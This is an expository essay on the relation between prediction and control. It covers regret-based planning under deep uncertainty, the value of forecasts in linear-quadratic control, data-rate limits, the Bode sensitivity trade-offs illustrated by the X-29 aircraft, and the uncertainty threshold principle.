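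These methods can't solve every problem. Goldberg points out that an agent's uncertainty may be so large that no sequence of actions is guaranteed to reach the goal.

### Avoiding the unpredictable part

Sometimes an agent can avoid the unpredictable system. Gwern offered a decision problem with two actions as a counterexample to any claim that chaos always limits control. One action leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict it a single step ahead. The other earns the largest possible reward. The best policy is to always choose the second action, and an agent can follow it perfectly without learning anything about the chaotic environment.

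This refutes the claim that an agent's performance in a world can never exceed its ability to predict everything in that world. The agent still needs to predict some outcomes, though, because it must know, or find out, that one action gives the maximum reward. Gwern assumes it can learn this by trial and error, which would be a poor method if a single visit to the chaotic environment were fatal.

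The example also depends on how good the safe action is. Suppose a perfect forecaster could earn 100 in the chaotic environment, while any other agent would average 50. If the safe action yields 100, an agent that cannot predict loses nothing by taking it. If it yields 60, the agent still takes it but ends up 40 below the forecaster. If there is no safe action, the gap is 50. Heninger could accept all of this, since his essay recommends avoiding chaos and his ceiling concerns dealings with the chaotic system itself. Gwern's problem shows that such a ceiling need not limit what an agent achieves overall, but how often a high-yielding safe action is available is an empirical question.

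An agent may also be able to create a safe action by changing the environment. In the forum discussion of the pinball essay, one reader suggested adding more flippers, or installing an electromagnet at the bottom of the table to stop the ball from falling between the flippers. Gwern listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as blocking off paths inside the machine, reprogramming its chips or paying a professional to play. Most of these are cheating, so a tournament player could not use them, but someone who only cared about the displayed score could.

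Gwern suggested that a government that cannot steer hurricanes could reduce their damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people build homes on exposed coasts. This policy works whichever year the storms come and whichever town they hit. It still relies on a forecast that hurricanes will keep striking those coasts, but long-run frequencies are much easier to forecast than one storm's path. A drawback is that people lose the benefit of living by the sea even in places that no storm reaches.

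### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Often no plan is best in every future. Suppose a city must choose between three water plans without knowing whether the coming decades will be wet, average or dry. Plan A is to build nothing and buy water when it runs short. Plan B is to recycle water and reduce waste. Plan C is to build a large reservoir and sell any surplus in a drought. The table gives each plan's cost in millions, with its regret in brackets, meaning how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for that future:

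| Plan | Wet | Average | Dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0) | 12 (4) | 30 (21) | 21 |
| B | 6 (5) | 8 (0) | 12 (3) | 5 |
| C | 15 (14) | 11 (3) | 9 (0) | 14 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is plan B. With plan B, the city will pay at most 5 million more than it would have with perfect foresight, whichever future occurs. The city doesn't need to assign probabilities to the futures to know this.

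That protection can be expensive. If the chance of a wet future is 90% and the other two have 5% each, plan A costs 3 million on average and plan B costs 6.4 million. A city with good reason to believe these probabilities would expect to pay more than twice as much for plan B, but it might still choose that plan if a bill of 30 million would bankrupt it.

But a planner doesn't need precise probabilities to use this objection. If average and dry futures are equally likely, plan A is cheaper than plan B on average only when the chance of a wet future is above about 69%. The city can then ask whether anyone is confident that the chance is that high, which is easier than estimating it.

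### Planning for hundreds of futures

Real planners have to consider many more than three futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such cases. A robust plan has an acceptable result in every future considered, and in practice planners use the method to look for plans that come close to this.

The analysts start with a plan, often the one an organisation already has. They run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions about conditions such as rainfall, demand and prices. Then they search the results for the combinations of conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Decision-makers consider probability at the end, when they judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify the cost of preventing them.

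In a 2010 study, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan risked high costs if three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Lempert and Groves identified this weakness in the plan without forecasting whether those conditions would occur.

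Lempert and Groves found that the plan led to high costs in fewer futures if the agency could revise it over time. In a stronger version of this adaptive plan, the agency would expand groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and storm-water capture if it saw shortages coming. Much of the improvement therefore came from feedback and short-range forecasts, which a fixed sequence of squeezes does not use.

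A result like this is a count of simulated futures, so a plan that fails in half as many of them may remove much more or less than half of the real risk. The result also depends on what the analysts count as a high cost.

A deeper objection is that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. If the city in the earlier example leaves out the dry future, the largest regrets become 4 for plan A, 5 for plan B and 14 for plan C, and the rule selects plan A. If the city instead keeps the dry future and adds one in which contamination shuts down the recycling works, so that plan B costs 40 million and the others cost 10 million, plan B's largest regret rises to 30 and the rule selects plan C.

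So the method still requires some prediction. Leaving a future off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including a far-fetched one can determine the result. Running thousands of simulations helps with unexpected combinations of known factors, but not with factors missing from the model.

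## How much a forecast is worth to a controller

Robust plans and feedback both need a little prediction. For simple systems, we can calculate exactly how much an agent would gain from predicting further ahead.

### An agent that pays for errors and for pushes

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, add costs and forecasts to the kind of system used earlier to explain feedback:

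x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

As before, x is the distance from the target, u the push, w the disturbance and A the growth factor of an error. B is the effect of one unit of push. Each step costs Q x² + R u², so the agent pays both for being off target and for pushing. (In the general case x, u and w are lists of numbers, and A, B, Q and R are matrices.)

The agent knows A, B, Q and R and always sees x. It also has k exact forecasts, so before choosing u(t) it knows the next k disturbances, from w(t) to w(t+k−1). With k = 1, it knows only w(t), the disturbance that arrives while u(t) takes effect. With k = 0, the agent learns of each disturbance only after it occurs.

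Take A = 2 and B = Q = R = 1, so errors double at every step if nobody acts. Let the disturbances be independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The best policy is then

u(t) = −1.62 x(t) − 0.81 w(t) − 0.31 w(t+1) − 0.12 w(t+2) − …,

where the agent drops the terms for disturbances it has no forecast of. The first term is ordinary feedback and stays the same however many forecasts there are. Each forecast gets 0.38 times the weight of the one before, and 0.38 is also the fraction of an error that the feedback leaves after one step (2 − 1.62). A distant disturbance hardly affects today's push because the agent will have many later chances to deal with it.

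To find the cost of this policy, let P be the total cost of starting one unit off target if no more disturbances arrive. The agent pays 1 for the error, then chooses the push that minimises u² + P(2 + u)². That gives P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P), so P = 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Write F for the 0.38, which is 2/(1 + P). For these values, the formula that Yu and colleagues derive for the average cost per step becomes

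P − [P²/(1 + P)] × (1 + F² + F⁴ + … + F²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

The factor in square brackets is about 3.43 and F² is about 0.146, which gives these costs:

| Forecasts | Average cost per step | Saved by the extra foresight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.24 | |
| 1 | 0.81 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| unlimited | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The agent controls the system even without forecasts. It typically stays within about 1.1 units of the target, hardly more than the size of one disturbance. If it stopped pushing, the typical error after ten steps would be nearly 600 units. The forum commenter who held that no agent can control more than it can predict was therefore wrong about this system, at least if "predict" refers to the disturbances.

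Unlimited foresight cuts the control cost by about 95%, so the reviewer who saw no relation between prediction and control was wrong too. Most of that reduction comes from very short forecasts. The first forecast removes 85% of the avoidable cost, and the first two together remove 98%.

The second forecast helps because the effect of an early push doubles with each step. Suppose the agent is on target and knows that a disturbance of +1 is about to strike. It can cancel the disturbance with a push of −1, for a penalty of 1 (the push squared). With one more step of warning, it can push by −½ a step early. This puts it half a unit off target for one step, and the offset then doubles to −1, which cancels the disturbance. The push and the offset each add a penalty of ¼, so the total is ½ instead of 1. ISEE-3's navigators used the same effect on a much larger scale.

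Forecasts are worth more when errors grow faster. If A is 5, as in Heninger's pinball, the average cost is 25.0 with no forecast, 0.96 with a one-step forecast and 0.04 with unlimited foresight. If A is 1, so errors persist without growing, the three figures are 1.62, 0.62 and 0.45. Even in the unstable system, the one-step forecast provides nearly all the benefit.

### Why long tasks don't need long forecasts

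Regret here is measured against an agent that knew every disturbance from the start. In the example with A = 2, the regret over T steps with k forecasts is about 4.01 × 0.146ᵏ × T. Five forecasts keep it below 1 over 1,000 steps, and eight keep it below 1 over a million.

Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any linear system that feedback can stabilise. A number of forecasts proportional to log T is enough to keep total regret below a fixed limit, and in some systems no method can manage with fewer. The result holds even if an opponent chooses the disturbances, within fixed bounds, to do as much damage as possible.

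The agent can get this result with a standard method called model predictive control. At each step it works out the best sequence of pushes for the forecasts it has, makes only the first push, and plans again with the latest measurement and one new forecast. Yu and colleagues simulated a vehicle following a figure of eight for 200 steps, and the controller's regret fell exponentially as they gave it more forecasts.

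For some patterns of disturbance, an agent needs even less foresight. If the disturbances are all +1 or all −1, and the agent doesn't know which, a forecast of one disturbance reveals all the others.

Heninger's prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the launch, which he treats as a limit on skill. In this model, the foresight an agent needs also grows only logarithmically with the length of the task. When A is 2, twelve forecasts, one for each bounce in Heninger's horizon, would keep the regret below 1 for more than two billion steps. The comparison is loose because the model's forecasts are exact and cover outside disturbances in a linear system, while a forecast of a pinball's path gets worse with every bounce.

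Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Liu and Seiler (2026), in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, judge controllers by their worst case and prove that the best achievable regret falls to zero as the preview gets longer. *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2026) extends the exponential bounds to nonlinear systems that become linear when described with extra variables. *Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) allows the objective to change during the task. The controller's memory of past disturbances needs to grow only with log T, but the bound on its regret also depends on how much the best policy changes over that time.

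### When the forecasts may be wrong

Exact forecasts are rare, so it matters how quickly errors reduce the benefit. In the example with A = 2, the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, and an agent that ignores forecasts has an average loss of 4.24 per step. Suppose the agent gets one forecast per step, with a random error whose standard deviation is σ. If it trusts the forecast completely, its average loss is 0.81 + 3.43σ² per step. An agent that knows σ should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + σ²) before using it.

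| Typical forecast error (σ) | Cost with full trust | Cost with the right amount of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 14.52 | 3.55 |

A forecast whose errors are half as large as the disturbances still prevents most of the avoidable loss. If the errors are twice as large as the disturbances, an agent that takes the forecast at face value does worse than it would with no forecast, but an agent that discounts it properly still benefits slightly.

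It is hard to know how much to trust a forecast. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers forecasts from a black box, such as a machine-learning system, with no guarantee of accuracy. Its controller has a trust setting λ between 0, which ignores the forecasts, and 1, which follows them fully. The paper bounds the ratio of the controller's cost to the cost with perfect foresight. The ratio is 1 with full trust and perfect forecasts, and it stays below a constant however bad the forecasts are. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) describes a controller that adjusts its trust as it runs. The bound on its cost ratio also approaches 1 when the errors are small, but includes an extra term for protection against hostile disturbances.

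Forecast errors also matter less the further ahead the forecast is. In the example, an error in the forecast of the next disturbance adds 3.43σ² to the cost. The same error adds 0.50σ² in the forecast one step further ahead, and 0.07σ² in the forecast two steps further ahead. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, prove a bound with this exponential decline for linear systems in general, with costs that may vary over time. This helps controllers, because distant forecasts are usually the least accurate. When errors grow with distance, a controller can still do better by using fewer forecasts than are available, and *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) gives a rule for choosing how many.

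Forecast errors can have little effect on a controller's performance. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) describes a trained controller that uses forecasts of solar power and demand to decide when a simulated battery should charge and discharge. Random errors of 30% in the forecasts raised the controller's regret by only 3.75%, from 1.60 to 1.66 cents per step. Longer training cut its regret by 36%, so its skill in using the forecasts mattered far more than their accuracy. But random errors tend to cancel out over time, and a real forecast that missed a whole week of cloud would probably do more harm.

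In other tasks, prediction and control get better or worse together. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which a controller had to follow targets while learning how they move. The controller's average prediction error and average regret both fell over time for targets on smooth paths, but rose for targets that moved randomly or kept switching behaviour.

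Even so, a model that predicts better overall may not lead to better actions. *The Prediction-to-Decision Gap* (2026) studies how uncertainty about a system's parameters affects the forecasts and first action of a controller that learns those parameters from limited data. In one example, two combinations of parameters accounted for about 35% of the estimated prediction risk but only 6% of the risk in the first action. More data on those two combinations would have improved the forecasts noticeably but the controller barely at all.

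### Following a moving target

During the Second World War, the future economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster. Statisticians in his unit found that forecasts for the month ahead did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. According to Arrow, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

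Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask when planners really need long-range forecasts. Their agent might be a firm that adjusts its output as prices change, or a government that adjusts a tax. In each period there is a best choice θ, which the agent cannot influence. The agent moves from its old choice X₀ to a new one X, and its loss for the period is

½ [(X − θ)² + α (X − X₀)²].

The first term penalises the distance from the target. The second penalises movement, with weight α. This penalty rises with the square of the change, so one large jump adds more loss than several small steps covering the same distance, which gives the agent a reason to start moving early. A discount factor β makes losses in later periods count for less.

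If m₀ is the agent's best estimate of the target for the current period, m₁ its estimate for the next and so on, the best choice is

X = s X₀ + b₀ m₀ + b₁ m₁ + b₂ m₂ + …, with bₜ = (s/α)(sβ)ᵗ.

The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.95, s is about 0.39, and the weights on the first three forecasts are about 0.39, 0.14 and 0.05. The weights on all later forecasts add up to about 0.03. The weights shrink by a constant factor from each forecast to the next, as in the model of Yu and colleagues. Larger adjustment costs make them shrink more slowly.

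When a target makes one sudden, permanent move, an agent that learns of it only at the start of the period in which it happens can reduce its total loss by 23% if it gets the warning one period earlier. A second extra period of warning reduces the loss by another 3%, and a third by less than half a percent. At α = 3, which Millner and Heyen regard as fairly large, the successive reductions are 23%, 7% and 2%.

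The general case is less obvious, because agents are usually much more uncertain about the distant future and so have more to learn about it. Millner and Heyen first consider slight improvements to forecasts that are almost worthless initially. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.95 and the variance of the agent's initial beliefs grows by about 5% with each period further ahead. A slight improvement in ten-period forecasts is then worth nearly twice as much as the same improvement in one-period forecasts. Based on this result alone, a research funder would put the money into long-range forecasting.

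The conclusion changes when later forecasts are accurate enough to replace earlier ones. A forecast made ten periods ahead will be followed by nine more forecasts of the same period, so it adds little if the later ones are accurate. Millner and Heyen give the agent a fixed total amount of forecast precision and calculate how it should divide this among lead times. In their examples, most of the precision should go to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Higher adjustment costs shift some of it to longer lead times, but even when these costs are very high, forecasts more than ten periods ahead should get very little.

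The model is a fairly demanding test because it penalises sudden movement, which makes long forecasts more useful. In an earlier model of a harvested natural resource, which Millner and Heyen cite, forecasts more than one step ahead had no value.

Millner and Heyen also point out that the agent in their model cannot affect the target. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world's decision about how much to emit, because emissions change the climate. An agent that controls a system often affects its target too, so the results of Yu and colleagues are more direct evidence about control. The loss in Millner and Heyen's model also depends only on the distance from the target, although in reality a mistake may do much more harm in some conditions than in others.

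### Decisions that nobody can adjust later

Long forecasts matter when an agent can act only once. The American Economic Association's summary of this research, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot switch two months later. The farmer needs a forecast in spring that covers the whole growing season, and accurate week-ahead forecasts would not replace it. Heninger's player, who cannot touch the ball after launching it, is in the same position.

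Many decisions lie between the farmer's and the firm's, because an agent can reverse them at a cost. Suppose a company can build a factory for 100 million before it knows whether demand will be strong or weak, which are equally likely. The factory will be worth 150 million if demand is strong, and the company will sell it if demand is weak.

If the factory could be sold for the full 100 million, the company should build it and would gain 25 million on average. A perfect forecast would add nothing, because the company could undo a mistake for free. If the resale price is 60 million, building gains only 5 million on average. With a forecast, the company would build only when demand was going to be strong and would gain 25 million on average, so the forecast is worth 20 million. If the resale price is 20 million, building loses 15 million on average, so a company without a forecast should not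 build, and the forecast is worth 25 million.

The company may also be able to wait until demand is known. If waiting costs it 12 million in lost profit when demand is strong, it gains 19 million on average without a forecast, even at the lowest resale price, so the forecast is worth only 6 million. Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this advantage of waiting in 1974, for developments that would permanently destroy a natural area. A long forecast is therefore most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and expensive to postpone.

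The mountain biker's trade-off between warning and delay applies to such decisions too. A city that needs three days to evacuate can do little with a 24-hour forecast of a hurricane's path. But according to AEA, 72-hour forecasts are now more accurate than 24-hour forecasts were 40 years ago.

### Learning when results come late

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the system. If it has to learn this by trial and error and results come late, it also has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused them.

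In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the effect in a deliberately simple task. A neural network labels images of handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct label. The reward depends only on the latest label, but the researchers made the learning method also credit earlier labels, over a horizon they varied from 1 to 256 steps. They counted how many labels the network had to produce in training before it was right 99% of the time.

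The amount of data the learner needed grew roughly linearly with the horizon, on top of a fixed amount. This is because credit given to irrelevant actions is pure noise. The variance of that noise grows in proportion to the horizon, and offsetting twice the variance takes twice as much data.

This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the precision needed for longer forecasts of a chaotic system. But it was measured on a task in which no action affects any later state, so it provides little evidence about learning to control a chaotic system. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the learner in their task never has to explore. The straight line fitted less well for short horizons and large networks. They found that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training on the computer game Dota 2 than on the digit task with a horizon of 1.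 They suggest that Dota's longer horizon could explain the gap, but they did not test this.

Researchers who train language models now face this problem in practice, because the models reason at length before they get any reward. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calculates that, for long chains of reasoning, the computation needed for standard training grows with the square of the chain's length. It proposes having the model summarise its progress and training it only on short stretches that start from a summary. *h1* (2025) reports that, with more computing time, a model trained mostly on short problems can match one trained on an even mix of lengths. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues in support of a different approach, which adapts the number of steps an agent may take to its current ability.

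Researchers can also forecast how well such learners will perform. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two games in which a program generates new levels. From small training runs, they accurately predicted how well agents would play after up to about 100 times as much training computation, without predicting individual moves.

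## When unpredictability does make control impossible

Better forecasts often make control easier, but an agent can usually keep a system near its target without them. Under some conditions, however, no policy can keep the system near its target, and several of these conditions involve a measurable kind of unpredictability.

### Too little information

In the one-variable system used earlier to explain feedback, an error grows by a factor a at each step. Suppose the controller's only information about the error is a message of R bits per step. Each bit has two possible values, so each message can distinguish at most 2ᴿ cases.

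Say the controller knows that the error lies somewhere in a range of width L. The message narrows this down to one of 2ᴿ parts of the range, and the controller can choose a different push for each part. Over the next step, each part stretches by a factor of a. A push can move a part but cannot shrink it, so the controller can do no better than slide all the parts on top of each other around the target. That leaves a range at least aL/2ᴿ wide, which is no wider than L only if

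R ≥ log₂ a.

If disturbances widen the range a little at every step, R must be strictly greater than log₂ a. This result is the data-rate theorem. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved a general version in the early 2000s, as did Girish Nair and Robin Evans.

For the nudged pinball, a is 5 and log₂ 5 is about 2.32 bits per bounce. A player who gets three bits per bounce can divide the range into eight parts. If disturbances shift the ball by up to 1 mm either way, the player can keep it within about 2.7 mm of its intended line indefinitely. With two bits, the range grows by a quarter at every bounce. Even with no disturbances and a starting error the width of an atom, that player will lose the ball after about 85 bounces. More computing power won't help, because the controller lacks information about the ball.

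When a system has several variables, only the directions in which errors grow add to the information rate the controller needs. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum rate for linear systems as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors above 1. If errors grow by factors of 5 and 2 in two directions and halve in a third, the controller needs log₂ 5 + log₂ 2, or about 3.32, bits per step.

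This form of the theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. On a noisy link, the controller may misread a bit, and the resulting error grows until a later message corrects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the chance of a mistake remaining uncorrected must therefore fall quickly enough to outpace this growth. To keep the pinball's average squared error bounded, that chance must shrink roughly as fast as 1/25ᵈ, where d is the number of bounces since the mistake.

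The classical theorem also assumes that the controller knows the growth factor. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits for controllers that know it only approximately. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits per step can be enough to stabilize the system even when the factor varies randomly with no upper limit.

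### Counting plans in a nonlinear system

In most chaotic systems, errors grow faster in some places than in others, so no single factor a applies everywhere. Mathematicians instead count open-loop plans. They choose a region where the system should stay and find the smallest number of plans such that, for every starting state in the region, at least one plan keeps the system there for τ steps. The invariance entropy is the long-run rate at which the logarithm of this number grows with τ.

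According to *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014), this entropy is the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the system in the region. It also equals topological feedback entropy, which *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (2012) describes as the rate at which a system generates information relevant to keeping it in the region.

A pinball player who must keep the ball within a fixed distance of its line needs five plans for one bounce, 25 for two and about 244 million for 12. Choosing the right plan before the launch takes about 28 bits of information, equivalent to placing the ball to within roughly the width of an atom. A player with feedback needs the same total but can collect it at 2.32 bits per bounce.

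The entropy depends on the goal as well as the system. Errors near the fixed point of the logistic map grow by a factor of 1.8 per step, so holding the population there takes at least log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits per step. Keeping it between 0.18 and 0.95 takes no information, because the population stays in that range without intervention, even though its motion is chaotic.

So there is an exact relation between unpredictability and control, but it involves only the unpredictability that would carry the system away from its goal. The relation also can't be reduced to one number per system. *Invariance Properties* points out that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it in a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems.

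### Acting too late

Measurements also become less useful as they age. Suppose a pinball player can measure the ball's position to within 10 micrometres and has to keep it within 2 cm of its line. Each bounce multiplies the measurement error by five, so if a nudge takes effect four bounces after the measurement it is based on, the error has grown to 10 μm × 5⁴, or 6.25 mm. After five bounces it has grown to 3.1 cm, which exceeds the 2 cm limit. The delay can therefore be at most four bounces, even if the player has a perfect model of the table and nudges perfectly.

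In general, the longest delay at which control still works is the prediction horizon for the controller's measurement error. The horizon limits how old a measurement can be when the controller acts on it, but not how long the controller can keep acting.

To tolerate a delay of ten bounces, the player would have to measure the ball's position to within about 2 nanometres. Disturbances during the delay make the limit stricter. If each bounce adds an unseen error of up to 0.1 mm, the total error can reach 4.4 mm after three bounces of delay and almost 22 mm after four, which exceeds the tolerance.

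The controller also has to account for the age of its measurements. If a player's information is one bounce out of date and the player nudges in proportion to the old error, the next error is 5x(t) − kx(t−1), where k is the strength of the response. No value of k makes the errors die away. To keep control, the player must work out where the ball is now from the old measurement and the nudges made since. In a system this unstable, the controller has to predict across the loop delay, which is the time from a measurement until the action based on it takes effect.

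### The price of holding an unstable aircraft

Delays in real machines come from many sources, such as sensors, computers, motors and bending structures. Engineers often describe their combined effect in terms of frequency. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, the sensitivity S(ω) is roughly the size of its effect with feedback divided by the size without it, so feedback halves the effect when S is ½ and doubles it when S is 2.

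Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that feedback cannot reduce sensitivity at every frequency. In its modern form, his result for linear systems is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the unstable growth rates).

A stable system has no unstable growth rates, so the right-hand side is zero, and any improvement at some frequencies causes an equal deterioration at others. In an unstable system, the total deterioration exceeds the total improvement, and the difference increases as the instability gets faster.

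Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt around but never get rid of it. In theory, the engineer could spread the dirt thinly over very high frequencies. In practice, hardware stops behaving as designed above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, Ω. If the growth rate is p, and feedback has to do nearly all its work below Ω, then the sensitivity somewhere must be at least about

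e^(πp/Ω).

Stein uses this to explain why people can balance long sticks but not short ones. He puts a person's bandwidth when balancing a stick at 10 to 15 radians per second. With a bandwidth of 12 and all the stick's weight at the top, the minimum is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick and about 8 for a 15 cm stick. When the minimum is 8, even small errors in the person's timing or strength will make the stick fall.

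The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Its designers made it unstable because this improves efficiency at supersonic speeds, but the instability was worse at subsonic speeds. Without control, a small pitching motion could double in about 0.12 seconds, which is too fast for a pilot to keep correcting. The growth rate was 6 per second, and Stein assumed an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second. Allowing for the performance the aircraft needed, he calculated a minimum peak sensitivity of about 1.75.

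That was too high to meet the usual military safety margins. Several design teams argued for a long time about the control system before agreeing that the limit was unavoidable. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement, and it then completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein derives a rule of thumb from this case that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

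Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis with detailed NASA models of the X-29 and confirmed the figure of 40. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate, but Grauer found that the main causes were the motors that move the control surfaces and the control law itself. In one model, the sensors and filters reduced the effective bandwidth to about 16. Adding terms that respond to how fast the aircraft's motion is changing raised it to about 40, because these terms predict the motion slightly ahead and so make up for some of the lag.

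Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable as the X-29. A simple estimate of its bandwidth made the aircraft look easier to control than the detailed models did, and the peak sensitivities in those models made it look less safe than it was. He concludes that Stein's method explains the limits well but is too imprecise for design.

Bode's result assumes that the controller learns about disturbances only from their effects. Advance warning can improve the trade-off, as it does for the mountain biker who sees a bend coming.

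### When a push has an unpredictable effect

In the cases so far, the controller has known how strongly its actions affect the system. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) found in *The uncertainty threshold principle* that if this strength varies unpredictably by more than a certain amount, no optimal policy exists for an unlimited future.

Suppose the error follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b(t) u(t) + w(t),

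where the effect b(t) of one unit of push has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. It varies independently at each step, so past effects reveal nothing about the next one. If the agent pushes by −k x(t), the existing error becomes (a − k b(t)) x(t). On average, its square changes by a factor of

(a − k)² + k²σ².

A stronger push removes more of the average error but adds more random error. The best compromise is k = a/(1 + σ²), which gives a factor of a²σ²/(1 + σ²). This is below 1 only if

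σ < 1/√(a² − 1).

For a = 5, the limit is about 0.20. The table shows the smallest average squared error the agent can maintain when the disturbance w(t) has a variance of 1:

| Standard deviation of the push's effect | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 26 |
| 0.25 | grows without limit |

At 0.25, the average squared error grows by at least 47% per step. Ranade and Sahai (2017) prove in *Control Capacity* that the limit holds for every policy based on present and past observations, including nonlinear ones. Systems whose errors grow more slowly tolerate much more variation. The limit is about 0.58 if errors double each step and about 2.2 if they grow by 10%.

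Added noise, such as w(t), has no such threshold. If the disturbances become ten times larger, so does the typical error in each of the first four rows, but it stays bounded. The size of a disturbance doesn't depend on how far the system is from its target. But the error from a misjudged push is proportional to the push, and a system further from its target needs a larger push, so the agent adds a larger new error when correcting it.

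If the agent knew b(t) just before acting, it could divide the push it wanted by b(t) and cancel the old error completely, as long as b(t) was not zero. This would keep the average squared error bounded even for σ above 0.20, where it is otherwise unbounded. This is the clearest case in which an agent loses control because it cannot predict the effect of its next push.

It is also a rather special case, because if the effect changes slowly, the agent can estimate it from recent pushes. The result also depends on what counts as control, and Ranade and Sahai calculate separate limits for stronger and weaker standards. To guarantee that the error always stays within fixed bounds when a is 5, the effect must never differ from its mean by more than 20%, the same tolerance as for the nudged pinball. If the effect follows a bell curve, which has no largest or smallest value, no policy can guarantee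 this.

A weaker standard requires the agent only to keep the error within bounds most of the time. For a bell curve and a = 5, the formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.41. Between 0.20 and 0.41, the agent can keep the error moderate nearly always, but rare runs of bad luck produce errors so large that the average squared error has no limit. Above 0.41, the chance that the error exceeds any given size approaches 100% under every policy.

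Unpredictable growth can defeat control too. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) gives the general condition when both the growth factor A and the effect B vary:

E[A²] − (E[A] E[B])² / E[B²] < 1,

where E stands for the average. If the effect of a push is exactly known, this means that the standard deviation of the growth factor must be below 1, whatever its mean. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) examines a third possibility, in which the scale of the measuring instrument varies unpredictably.

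These results had practical interest for economists, who model economies whose response to policy varies unpredictably, and who usually discount the future. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, show that discounting can hide a loss of control. Suppose the left-hand side of the condition above is 1.03 and the planner multiplies losses by 0.95 for each period of delay. An optimal policy then exists, because the discount shrinks future losses by 5% per period, while a policy can hold their growth to 3%. But under the optimal policy, the average squared error still grows by at least 3% every period. Ku and colleagues therefore advise planners to check stability separately.

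### How much disorder one bit can remove

The data-rate theorem is about a system whose errors grow. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a bound that covers any system, using entropy as a measure of uncertainty. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, while a lamp that is certainly off has none. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

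ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback can remove, ΔH_open is the most entropy that a controller can remove without measuring the state, and I is the information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

A measurement that provides I bits of information reduces the controller's uncertainty from H to H − I on average. The action chosen from that measurement then works like an open-loop action on the remaining uncertainty, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds that ΔH_open must be the maximum over all possible starting probabilities, because a measurement may reveal that the system is in a condition where acting blindly works unusually well.

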